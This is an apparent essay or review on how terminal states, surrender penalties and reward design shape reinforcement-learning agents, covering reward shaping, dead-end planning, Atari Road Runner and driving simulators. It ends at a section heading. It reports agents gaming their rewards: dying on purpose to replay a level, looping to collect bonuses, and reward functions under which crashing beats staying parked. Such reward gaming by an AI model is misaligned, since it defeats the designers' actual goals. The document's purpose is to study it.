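Bahrpeyma states the general condition that the leftover must not depend on the agent's actions. A terminal potential of C/γᴺ also satisfies it, since the leftover is then C at every exit. According to Bahrpeyma, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses a final potential of this form to convert exploration bonuses into potential-based ones. A terminal potential of zero is simpler for most designers, but they have to set it explicitly. As Bahrpeyma points out, a program that learns its potentials from data will not necessarily learn a value of zero for terminal states. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), whose method keeps improving its potential throughout training, adopts the same requirement for finite episodes.

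### The drop at the goal

The zero rule can make the bonus for reaching the goal large and negative. Suppose γ = 0.99, the potentials rise by 5 per square, and the square next to the goal has a potential of 95. The bonus is about 4 for the step onto that square and −95 for the next step, into the goal. If the reward is 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step, the total reward for that last step is −86. A designer who sees this in the reward log may reasonably conclude that the agent is being trained to avoid the goal.

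But the agent loses the same 95 whatever it does from that square. If it waits one step and then enters the goal, it loses 0.95 in bonuses by waiting and 0.99 × 95 = 94.05 by entering, for a total of 95. If it waits forever, it loses 0.95 per step, for a discounted total of 0.95/0.01 = 95. It would also lose 95 by taking any other exit next to that square. The drop therefore cannot affect the choice between these options, which depends only on the original rewards, including the goal's +10. Giving the goal a potential of 100 would remove the drop, but it would also favour the goal over the other options. That looks harmless here, but the pit example shows what can happen when another exit has a potential as well.

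Grześ explains that the final drop "neutralises" the bonuses the agent collected on the way up. If the potentials fell along the way, the last step gives a positive bonus that offsets the earlier losses. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly explain that each step takes back the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to take back what it added. They also connect the rule to Wiewiora's earlier result that, for simple learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as initial value estimates. A terminal state has a value of zero by definition, so its initial estimate should be zero too.

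A more serious objection is that Grześ's rule can hinder exploration. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task whose only reward is at the goal. Under the rule, all episodes that miss the goal have the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀), whether the agent came close or went the wrong way, so comparing returns gives it no lasting reason to search near the goal. The paper therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes, which gives the agent a direction to search in but removes the guarantee about the optimal policy.

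Grześ allows an exception for R-max, an algorithm that assumes a very high value for any state it has not yet tried often enough. When R-max plans, its simulated episodes end at these unknown states. Zero potentials there would remove every effect of shaping on exploration, so he permits any non-negative potential. The real terminal states still need a potential of zero once the algorithm knows them. This seems a better compromise than non-zero potentials at every terminal state, since the extra incentive disappears as the agent explores.

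### Learning near a bad exit

Preserving the optimal policy does not guarantee that the agent behaves well while learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this on a 9 × 9 grid in which a line of lava with a single gap separates the start from the goal. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. They trained agents that could see only a small area around themselves, with ten runs for each form of reward. The potential was 0 at the goal and the lava. Elsewhere, it was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start.

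Because these potentials are negative, the zero rule makes the potential jump up whenever an episode ends. Halfway along the route, using straight-line distance, a step into lava earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The step into lava gives the agent at once what it would otherwise collect over the rest of the route. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to 1 whether the agent dies or succeeds, so lava is never the best choice. But an agent that has not yet found the goal has little experience of the reward that makes success better than death, and the training algorithm, PPO, learns largely from rewards over single steps and short stretches.

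Deaths in lava did increase early in training. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| Shaping | 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Shortest route around obstacles | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Straight-line distance | 53.3% | 58.2% |

Agents shaped by shortest-route distance nevertheless learned faster than unshaped ones with both views, although the result for the larger view was only just significant. They died more often early on but found the gap sooner. The straight line to the goal often crosses the lava, and shaping by straight-line distance led to more deaths without any clear gain in learning speed. Early deaths matter little in a simulator, but a designer training a physical robot might not accept them.

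Adding a constant to all non-terminal potentials changes these effects without changing the optimal policy. With negative potentials, an agent that stands still earns (1 − γ)|Φ| per step, a small survival bonus. Raising the potentials by 1 turns this bonus into a small step penalty and makes the last step into the goal a loss. Müller and Kudenko found that such a shift can improve learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried the shift on a version of the grid with a wall in place of the lava, where 3 of 10 agents shaped by the shortest route had looped and never learned the task. In those runs, an episode that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (about 2.5 to 2.8) than one that reached the goal (about 2.1), which made the survival bonus a plausible cause. With the shift, 2 of 10 agents still failed, so the bonus cannot fully explain the failures.

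All of these bonuses cancel over an episode. The same experiments included one that doesn't, because it paid for progress towards the goal and charged nothing for moving away, as in the bicycle task. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned to reach the goal. On the lava grid, only 7.7% of their early episodes ended in lava, fewer than without shaping, because the agents earned more by moving back and forth than by ending the episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of the same risk in reward functions written by language models, which need not have the potential-based form. If such a function pays bonuses at every step, it can favour longer episodes.

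*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes et al., 2025) gives up the potential-based form but tries to keep its guarantee. As Bahrpeyma describes the method, it uses the agent's own value estimates to correct the bonus at every step, so that an action that is worse under the original rewards stays worse after shaping. The total bonus may then differ between exits. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, the method kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than training without shaping. The guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies, and the corrections are only as good as the value estimates they use.

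## Planning with dead ends and a price for giving up

In most of the examples so far, failure ended the episode and stopped the costs. Planning researchers often use models in which only the goal ends the episode. In these models, a robot that falls down a staircase is in a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. If every step costs 1, the robot incurs that cost forever, so failing never lowers its total cost. But when no policy is certain to avoid the fall, expected cost is infinite for every policy and is no longer a useful way to compare them. A common fix is to let the agent give up at a fixed cost.

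### Infinite cost for every policy

Suppose a delivery robot can make one attempt at a delivery. The attempt costs 30 and succeeds with probability 0.9. If it fails, the robot is stuck in a dead end and incurs a cost of 1 per step from then on. The expected cost is therefore 30 + 0.1 × ∞ = ∞. An attempt that succeeds with probability 0.01 also has infinite expected cost, and so does waiting at the depot at a cost of 1 per step. No policy is proper, so the 1991 theorem of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis doesn't apply, and minimising expected cost gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

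In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012), Kolobov, Mausam and Weld divide such problems into three classes, according to whether the agent can avoid the dead ends and how bad it is to enter one. (An MDP is a Markov decision process.)

In the first class, the agent can avoid every dead end from its known starting state, for example by taking a corridor that leads round the staircase. The usual Bellman equation holds, except that J is infinite at the dead ends. Value iteration over all states never finishes, because the estimates for the dead ends keep growing. Kolobov and colleagues show that heuristic search can still find an optimal policy. It starts from estimates that are too low and updates only the states that might be visited under the policy that currently looks best. As the estimate for a dead end grows, policies that lead there stop looking best, and the search no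 longer visits it. Some search algorithms keep updating a state until its value settles, so they need a small change to avoid updating a dead end forever.

### A finite price

In the second class, the agent may enter a dead end whatever it does, but the designer can assign a finite penalty D to failure. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a music fan who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A scheduled flight with a connection is much cheaper but might arrive too late. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the fan should take the scheduled flight.

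The obvious model adds a cost of D when the agent enters a dead end, then ends the episode. Kolobov and colleagues point out that the planner does not know in advance which states are dead ends, and that a state from which the goal is still reachable can have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose D = 100 and a state's only action costs 1.01, reaching the goal with probability 0.01 and a dead end with probability 0.99. The expected cost from that state is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, while a dead end costs 100.

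They therefore let the agent pay D and give up in any state where continuing would cost at least that much on average:

J(i) = min{ D, min over u of [ g(i, u) + Σ_j p(j | i, u) J(j) ] }.

The proof that the result is an ordinary SSP gives every state an extra action that costs D, the penalty for giving up, and leads straight to the goal state. Giving up and succeeding therefore end in the same terminal state. Giving up immediately is now a proper policy, so the lowest expected cost is finite from every state.

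For the delivery robot, surrendering has a cost of D and attempting the delivery has an expected cost of 30 + 0.1D, so surrendering is better when D is below 30/0.9, or about 33.3. If an attempt has a cost of C before any penalty and succeeds with probability p, the agent should surrender when D is below C/p. With a success probability of 0.001, the robot would surrender at any penalty below 30,000. The same kind of comparison arises when a language model is allowed to decline to answer a question.

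A finite penalty can make an agent give up even when there are no dead ends. Suppose a robot drives to a bridge at a cost of 10. Half the time the bridge is open, and the rest of the trip costs 10. Otherwise, the robot has to take a detour that costs 100 but always succeeds. With a penalty of D = 50, the robot gives up whenever the bridge is closed, so it fails half its deliveries although it could complete them all.

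The option to surrender later also lowers the expected cost of setting out. With D = 50, that cost is 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 40, so the robot sets out rather than surrendering at the depot, which costs 50. If it could surrender only at the depot, setting out would cost 10 + 5 + 50 = 65, and it would never leave.

A small change in D can have a large effect on how often the agent succeeds. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, a safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while a risky one costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so one optimal policy always succeeds and another succeeds only half the time. The safe action is best when D is above 4, the risky action is best when D is between 2 and 4, and giving up immediately is best when D is below 2. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose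 D, but they find that a suitable value is usually easy to guess from the problem.

### Putting success first

In the third class, D is infinite. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of planning a climb of Mount Everest, where every route carries a risk of death and the climbers may put an infinite price on their lives. All policies again have infinite expected cost, so the criterion has to change. A policy more likely to reach the goal is always better. If two policies are equally likely to reach it, the better one has the lower average cost over successful episodes.

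The planner first finds the highest probability of success, P. It equals 1 at the goal, and elsewhere

P(i) = max over u of Σ_j p(j | i, u) P(j).

It then finds the lowest cost of success, using only the actions that attain this maximum:

J(i) = min over these u of [ g(i, u) + Σ_j (p(j | i, u) P(j) / P(i)) J(j) ].

The fraction in front of J(j) is the probability of moving to j, given that the episode will end in success. Dead ends have P = 0, so they drop out of the sum.

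For example, suppose the delivery robot can choose between two routes:

- The field track costs 1. With probability 0.8 the robot arrives, and otherwise it comes to a stretch of mud, which costs 45 to cross and traps the robot half the time.
- The road costs 8. With probability 0.9 the robot arrives, and otherwise it gets stuck.

Both routes succeed with probability 0.9. On the field track, one successful trip in nine crosses the mud, so the average cost of a successful trip is 1 + 45/9 = 6. On the road, the average is 8, so the robot takes the field track.

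In *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) proposed the same criterion for a wider class of problems, which also allows negative costs. Kolobov and colleagues learned of his work only after submitting their own. He illustrates the criterion with a small problem in which the agent has four possible first actions.

| First action | Probability of success | Expected cost, all episodes | Expected cost, successful episodes |
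|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| a₂ | 0.95 | 2.1 | 2.05 |
| a₃ | 0.05 | −0.9 | 0 |
| stay | 0 | ∞ | none |

Action a₃ gives the agent a reward of 1 and usually leads to a dead end where every further step has zero cost. An agent that minimises expected cost takes a₃ and fails 95% of the time. The dead end is not a terminal state, but staying there adds no cost, so entering it has the same effect on total cost as ending the episode. Under Teichteil-Königsbuch's criterion, the agent takes a₁. (Teichteil-Königsbuch gives 1.85 for the successful episodes of a₂, but his calculation, 1.95/0.95, comes to 2.05.)

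The equation for P is not enough by itself, as the action "stay" shows. After waiting for one step, the agent can still take a₁ and succeed with probability 0.95, so waiting also attains the maximum. An agent that chose actions only by P could wait forever and never succeed. Teichteil-Königsbuch proves that his method avoids this if every step outside the goal has a positive cost.

He also tested whether discounting could replace his method. Discounting keeps the total cost of a dead end finite, so the discount factor in effect sets a penalty for reaching one. On two standard planning benchmarks with unavoidable dead ends that all cost the same, discounting led to the same policies as his method, provided γ was large enough.

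He then built two grid worlds in which some failures cost more than others. In one, two routes to the goal were equally likely to succeed, but after a failure every later move cost an extra 1 on the first route and an extra 3 on the second. The discounted agents took the first route because failing cost less there, although their successful trips cost more. In the other grid, the route with the higher failure cost was also more likely to reach the goal, and the discounted agents accepted a lower probability of success to avoid it, even with γ above 0.99.

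But ignoring the cost of failed episodes can also lead to odd choices. If we count costs up to success or failure, the field track costs 1 + 0.2 × 45 = 10 on average and the road costs 8. The robot takes the field track only because half of its high-cost trips through the mud end in failure and are left out of the average. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* studies a criterion that still puts the probability of success first but then minimises the average cost of all episodes, including failures. The robot would take the road under this criterion.

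### The corrected theorem

In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov and colleagues claimed that, once D exceeds some finite threshold, the finite-penalty problem has exactly the same optimal policies as the infinite-penalty one. Kolobov has since added a correction to the paper's publication page, saying that this result, Theorem 7, is wrong and referring readers to a theorem in his dissertation.

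The two routes show how the original claim can fail. If D is above 90, a robot that meets the mud is better off crossing it than giving up. The field track then costs 10 + 0.1D and the road costs 8 + 0.1D, so the road is better no matter how large D is. But under the infinite-penalty criterion, the field track is better.

A weaker claim does hold. When D is large enough, every optimal policy reaches the goal with the highest possible probability, as both routes do here. If one policy is more likely to reach the goal than another, then as D grows, D times the difference in probability eventually exceeds any difference in their other costs.

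A large finite penalty often works well. Kolobov and colleagues solved 21 problems from two planning competitions, most of them with unavoidable dead ends. With D = 500, they found policies that were optimal under both criteria, at least ten times faster than by solving the infinite-penalty version directly. Raising D to 500 million increased solution time by at most half. This speed depended on heuristics that recognised most dead ends and immediately gave them the value D. Without them, solution times rose by orders of magnitude, because an estimate that starts at 0 and grows by 1 per update needs D updates to reach the right value.

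### What a small gain in probability is worth

Suppose the delivery robot can also hire an escort, which raises the total cost of the attempt from 30 to 3,000 and its probability of success from 0.9 to 0.901. The table gives the expected cost of each option at three penalties.

| Penalty D | Surrender | Ordinary attempt | Escorted attempt | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 32 | 3,002 | surrender |
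| 100 | 100 | 40 | 3,010 | ordinary attempt |
| 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 500,030 | 498,000 | escorted attempt |

With a finite penalty D, the robot will pay up to D × 0.001 for this gain in probability, or 0.1 when D = 100. It hires the escort only if D is above 2,970,000. If the robot instead maximizes its probability of success before considering cost, it hires the escort at any price and never gives up while it has any chance of success, even one in a million.

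This makes the infinite penalty a doubtful model of the Everest example. Climbers who valued their lives infinitely would stay at home, but under this criterion staying at home is as bad as dying on the way up, because neither reaches the summit. Maximising the probability of reaching the summit also minimises the risk of death only if the climbers cannot turn back. Separate finite penalties for turning back and for a fatal fall would describe their choice better.

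In *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026) let a human operator set a minimum probability of success instead. The planner then minimises the average cost of the successful episodes. They prove that the best policy may depend on the cost the agent has already accumulated as well as on its current state.

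The bridge example suggests why. If the robot always completes the delivery, half the trips cost 20 and half cost 110, for an average of 65. If the operator requires a success probability of only 0.5 and the robot can abandon the trip, it can do so whenever the bridge is closed, which lowers the average cost of its successful trips to 20. Similarly, a robot that has already accumulated a high cost may do better to fail on purpose, even if finishing would add little, because a high-cost success would raise the average over successful trips.

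Counting the cost of every episode does not remove this incentive if surrendering has no cost. Suppose the robot must succeed at least 80% of the time, and an ordinary attempt succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 30. If the robot surrenders immediately in one episode out of nine, it still succeeds 80% of the time, and its average cost falls to 26.7. Methods with a zero-cost give-up action tend to favour failure, which *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) calls a "failure-seeking bias".

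Their own method gives the agent a reward for reaching the goal, and they derive a formula for a reward large enough to guarantee the required probability of success. The reward plays a similar role to D, so the formula partly solves the problem of choosing D. On two benchmark domains, their method had a much lower expected cost than one that puts success first, and it avoided the bias towards failure.

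### Learning where the dead ends are

A planner is given the transition probabilities, but a learning agent may have to enter a dead end to identify it. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the cap of Kolobov and colleagues to this setting and adds the requirement that the agent can reset whenever it is stuck. In a plan, incurring the penalty D ends the episode, but when a robot gets stuck in a real building, someone also has to carry it back to the start.

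*Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (De Mari Pereira and de Barros, Reinforcement Learning Conference, 2026) introduces two algorithms for SSPs with dead ends. The motivation is that undiscounted learning may diverge when the goal is out of reach, while discounting may produce policies that are worse at reaching it. Finite-Penalty Q-learning builds on Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the cost Q(i, u) of taking action u in state i and acting optimally afterwards. Dual Dyna-Q is model-based, so the agent also learns how its actions change the state and uses this model to plan.

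The simplest way to add a finite penalty to Q-learning is to cap the value of the next state. After an action that costs g and leads to state j, the agent moves its estimate towards

g + min{ D, min over v of Q(j, v) }.

Applying the cap in the wrong place can change the robot's decision. With D = 33, the delivery robot should give up, because the attempt costs 33.3 on average. If the algorithm instead capped the total cost of each attempt at 33, a success would count as 30 and a failure as 33 instead of 63. The average would be 30.3, and the robot would wrongly make the attempt.

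De Mari Pereira and de Barros tested their algorithms on grid navigation and on planning problems written in a probabilistic planning language. They report that the algorithms reliably reached the goal at low cost and did significantly better than standard model-free and discounted methods. These experimental results do not guarantee a particular success rate on other problems. With a finite penalty, the best policy may succeed always, half the time or never, depending on D, as in the example with the safe and the risky action. A better learning algorithm does not change that.

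In *Reinforcement Learning with Utility-Based Semantic for Goals*, Polar, Delgado and Freire (2024) argue that both discounts and penalties can lead to a trade-off between cost and success that the designer didn't want. Their two variants of Q-learning replace both with a utility function that values reaching the goal and keeping costs low. The designer sets the function's parameters, and the agent maximises its expected utility. Their experiments show that the trade-off follows these parameters, but the designer still has to decide how much cost a higher chance of success is worth.

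## Games and driving simulators in which failing can pay

The planning models included an explicit penalty for failure, but the designer of a video game or driving simulator may never have chosen one. How much the agent loses by failing then depends on the rewards it would otherwise have collected and on whether the program ends the episode or returns the agent to an earlier point and lets it continue.

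### Dying to replay a level

*Road Runner* is an Atari 2600 game in which the player controls a cartoon bird chased by a coyote. According to the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium documentation for the game, the player starts with three lives and loses one when, for example, the coyote catches the bird, a truck hits it or it falls off a cliff. The player earns 100 points for a pile of birdseed and 1,000 for getting a truck to hit the coyote. Points are the only reward, so losing a life does not directly reduce the reward.

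*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learn to get killed on purpose in Level 1 of the Atari game Road Runner. An agent that dies at exactly the right moment repeats part of the level, where it earns more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. When the researchers blocked the usual way of dying, one agent found another after 16 million frames of play. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote to kill it.

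Unlike the robot that steps into the stairwell, the *Road Runner* agent benefits from dying only if the episode continues, because it can then collect more points on the stretch it replays. Its behavior is therefore not self-termination.

A simplified version of the game shows when the trick works. Suppose that a stretch of Level 1 pays 1,000 points and that an agent which dies at the end of it starts the stretch again. An agent that goes on to Level 2 earns x points per life there and restarts on Level 2 after each death. With three lives, the two strategies return

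- going on to Level 2 at once: 1,000 + 3x
- dying twice on purpose, then going on: 3,000 + x

Dying on purpose on Level 1 is better for a player who earns fewer than 1,000 points per life on Level 2. A beginner who earns 200 per life there would get 1,600 points by going on and 3,200 by dying first. A skilled player who earns 5,000 per life there would get 16,000 by going on and 8,000 by dying first. But an agent that spends its lives on Level 1 gets little practice on Level 2, so its points per life there stay low.

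Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score even though a very different policy would raise it. They note that the ordinary game gives agents a reason to avoid dying on Level 1, but their agents never became good enough to learn this. It is therefore not clear that the score causes the behaviour. In the corridor with a pit payoff of −5, however, the pit is the best exit no matter how much the robot practises.

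Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty for each death on Level 1. The penalty was 15,000 points larger than the best return any agent had achieved, so dying could never be worthwhile. These agents died much less often than agents without the penalty, but their death rate did not appear to fall to zero, and at random times an agent got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly. The reward cannot explain these deaths. In *Pong*, another Atari game, the researchers traced similar lapses to forgetting, after finding that the rate at which a trained agent attempted forbidden moves fell only when they switched off learning.

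Some training programs cannot use such a penalty because they replace every reward with −1, 0 or +1 according to its sign, which lets one algorithm handle games with very different scores. The penalty for a death is then at most 1, the same size as the reward for a single pile of birdseed. Because of this limit, Saunders and colleagues could not make the penalty larger than the total return in *Space Invaders*.

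### A lost life or the end of the game

A designer can also remove the incentive to replay Level 1 by treating every lost life as a terminal state. In the simplified game, dying at the end of the stretch then yields a return of 1,000 and going on yields 1,000 + x, so going on is better for any positive x. The game doesn't have to restart when the episode ends. For their *Space Invaders* agent, Saunders and colleagues ended the episode at each lost life but reset the game only after the last one. The next episode then begins wherever the game puts the player.

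Researchers have disagreed about whether an episode should end when the player loses a life. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) compares the practices of groups that used the same collection of Atari games. In the first benchmark results, from 2013, an episode ended only when the game was over. Mnih and colleagues, whose DQN program made the collection famous in 2015, ended training episodes at every lost life but tested the agent on whole games. Both conventions were common when Machado and colleagues wrote their review.

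The argument for ending the episode when an agent loses a life is that the agent otherwise has trouble learning why lives matter. Discounting makes this even harder to learn. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, each life lasts 500 steps and γ = 0.99. The table shows the value of starting with different numbers of lives.

| Lives left | Total points | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 | 100.00 |
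| 2 | 1,000 | 99.996 |
| 1 | 500 | 99.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent loses its first life at once, it scores 500 fewer points, but its discounted value drops by less than 0.01 because the missing points would have come from the third life, more than 1,000 steps later. An algorithm that estimates values from noisy experience is unlikely to detect such a small difference. If a lost life is terminal, the same death lowers the value from 99.3 to 0.

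The argument against treating a lost life as the end of an episode is that the agent trains on a different problem from the one it is tested on. Without discounting, the two problems are equivalent if the value of each life doesn't depend on how the previous one ended. In the example, the agent loses 500 points by dying early under either rule. The problems differ when the time or place of a death affects what comes next, as in *Road Runner*. They also differ in any game that takes points away over time. If the agent loses a point at every step, it can stop the losses in training by dying once, but in the real game it would have to lose all its lives.

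Machado and colleagues cite a 2016 finding that ending episodes when the agent loses a life can harm performance. They recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because of this finding and partly because a general agent should need as little game-specific information as possible. This rule is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it also means accepting that a high score may come from odd play. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what human players would consider the main goal.

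### Crashing, parking and arriving

A driving simulator usually ends the episode when the car crashes, so the car can't try again within that episode. Whether driving until it crashes can still be worthwhile depends on the reward the car collects before the crash and the reward it would get by not setting out. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They studied ten of these in detail, all published from 2017 to 2020, and wrote to the researchers for information missing from the papers.

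For each reward function, they estimated the return of three trips, in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway, stays parked, or arrives safely. They assumed that anyone with a stake would rather leave a car parked than send it on a trip certain to end in a collision, so the reward function should give the parked car a higher return than the crash. They could make these estimates for nine of the ten functions because crashes appeared to be impossible in the tenth task.

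Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. The table shows four that failed the test and one that passed, which was for crossing an intersection.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, which also imitates human drivers (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
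| Behaviour and motion planning (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward function gives 1 point for every metre of progress towards the destination. Halfway through a 1 km trip, the car has 500 points, plus 3 for reaching 60 km/h. A collision that wrecks the car subtracts 0.00002 points, about what the car gains by moving 0.02 mm. Leaving the lane in the crash subtracts another 2, so the total reward for the trip is 501 points.

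In all five rows, arriving has a higher return than crashing, so crashing is not optimal for a car that can drive safely. But setting out has a higher return than staying parked, even when a crash is certain, because ending the trip early forfeits only the remaining rewards, not those the car has already received.

If we treat the reward for distance as a shaping bonus, the 500 points are the potential left over at the crash. Grześ's zero-potential rule would remove them, but crashing would still be better than not driving, because the remaining rewards are 3 for arriving, about 1 for crashing and 0 for staying parked.

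Rewarding distance also causes problems when there is no crash. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Both make the same progress on average, but passengers would surely rather have a ride cancelled than be stranded halfway.

The estimates depend on assumptions about speed, route length and time limits. Knox and colleagues invite readers to try others, and expect the qualitative results to hold. But one assumption seems to matter a great deal for the planning function from 2020, which penalises the car for driving slower than its desired speed. Knox and colleagues keep that speed at 60 km/h even while the car is parked, although the agent sets it. If the agent lowers the desired speed almost to zero, most of the penalty disappears, and the car still earns 7.5 points per second for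 keeping its distance from other vehicles, which acts as a survival bonus. After a penalty of 1 per second for not moving and 50 for running out of time, six minutes of parking return about 6.5 × 360 − 50 = 2,290. Parking then returns more than crashing, as it should, but also more than arriving.

Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, although nearly all the original researchers trained with it. Discounting would make a later crash count for less at the start of the episode. With ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, a penalty 30 seconds ahead has about 5% of its undiscounted weight.

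### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

The two functions that passed still differ from human judgement in how much risk they allow. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the probability of a safe arrival, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

return from parking = p × (return from arriving) + (1 − p) × (return from crashing).

The best policy is to drive if the car arrives more often than this, and to stay parked otherwise. With the seven functions that failed the first test, driving is better even at p = 0.

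In the intersection task, a car has to turn left across other traffic. The reward is −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. A step lasts 0.2 seconds, and a successful crossing takes an estimated 4 seconds. The episode ends after 20 seconds if the car has not crossed.

1. A successful crossing takes 20 steps and returns −0.2 + 1 = 0.8.
2. A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
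3. Waiting until time runs out takes 100 steps and returns −1.
4. Setting the two options equal gives −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835.
5. At this rate, the car completes 9.1/1.8, or about 5.06, crossings for every crash. The crash itself adds half a crossing, which makes 5.56 crossings per collision.
6. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car drives roughly 110 metres per collision.

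Under this reward function, a car should drive if it crashes in one crossing out of seven, but stay where it is if it crashes in one out of five.

The time limit affects this result as much as the collision penalty does. The same researchers allowed 60 seconds for intersections where the car's view was blocked. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, only the return from waiting changes, from −1 to −3. Because waiting is now worse, the break-even probability falls to 7.1/10.9, or about 0.65, and the car should drive even if it crashes in one crossing out of three.

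The second function that passed the first test comes from LeTS-Drive, a system from 2019 for driving through crowds. It charges 0.1 for each tenth of a second and another 0.1 for each change of speed. The penalty for a collision is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. Knox and colleagues put the break-even probability at 0.9617, which means about one crash in 26 trips, or one per 1.02 km. (They print a return of −515.71 for the crash, but their own formula gives about −2,342, which is the value that leads to 0.9617.)

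LeTS-Drive gives no reward for arriving, so its task is a shortest-path problem in which every return is negative. If an obstacle permanently blocks the car, waiting loses 1 point per second without limit, because LeTS-Drive does not discount. Rolling slowly into the obstacle loses little more than 500 points and ends the episode, so colliding gives a higher return than waiting if the expected wait is much longer than 500 seconds. Training would probably not reveal this, because the program stops any run that reaches 120 seconds and discards it.

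Knox and colleagues compare these rates with human drivers. They take the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most collisions per kilometre, and multiply it by 37 to estimate how often such drivers would crash when drunk. None of the nine functions requires a car to drive more safely than that. Under the strictest, LeTS-Drive, a car could crash 2,000 times as often and still be acceptable, which implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision.

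The comparison is rough because police reports miss many small collisions, and 20 metres of intersection are more dangerous than 20 metres of open road. Also, one of the nine functions was written for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say real safety standards should not apply to it. But these differences are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold gap, let alone the roughly 18,000-fold gap for the intersection.

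### Choosing a larger penalty

A designer can work backwards from a standard of safety to the penalty it requires. At the intersection, matching the drunk teenager's rate of one collision per 2,000 km means about 100,000 successful crossings per crash. Arriving is worth 1.8 more than waiting, so a crash has to be worth about 180,000 less than waiting. The penalty would therefore have to rise from 10 to roughly 180,000.

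The main objection to such a penalty is that the car may never learn to drive. Early in training, it might crash in one crossing out of ten. With a penalty of 10, attempting to cross has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 10.1 = −0.29, which is better than −1 for waiting. With a penalty of 180,000, the expected return is about −18,000. Waiting is then the right choice at the car's present skill, but it gives the car no chance to improve.

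Knox and colleagues reply that the reward function should reflect how much risk is acceptable on the road, regardless of the car's current ability. A designer can help the car learn by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or by starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. This leniency is gone by the end of training, so it does not change which policy is best under the final reward. This seems right in principle, but if the penalty rises too fast for the car's progress, the car stops driving again.

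They also suggest measuring every part of the reward in money, so the designer doesn't have to invent a separate weight for each. For fatal accidents, the designer could use the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for preventing one statistical death, but passenger comfort and broken traffic laws are harder to price.

The tests show how each reward function ranks trips, not whether any trained car crashed on purpose. Knox and colleagues found no blatant case of deliberate crashing in the driving papers, and they suspect that researchers had already removed such behaviour by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the rewards until the trained car drove acceptably. A reward function chosen this way may work only with the algorithm and amount of training its designers used. A better algorithm or longer training could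 bring the car closer to the policy the function actually rewards.

These reward functions come from research published by 2020, so they don't show how companies train cars today. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still finds that driving researchers pay too little attention to reward design, and adds that the right balance between aims depends on the region, the weather and the type of road. A penalty that leads to an acceptable crash rate at one intersection may therefore allow far too many crashes at another, especially one with a longer time limit.

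## Imitation learning with a learned reward

The driving researchers wrote their reward functions by hand. In imitation learning, the designer instead records an expert doing the task, and the agent learns to imitate the expert. Some imitation methods still use reinforcement learning, with a reward that a second program learns from the recordings. A learned reward can also contain a survival bonus or a step penalty that no designer put there. The bonus or penalty comes from the formula that turns the second program's output into a reward, combined with the zero that the agent receives after the episode ends.

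### From a discriminator to a reward

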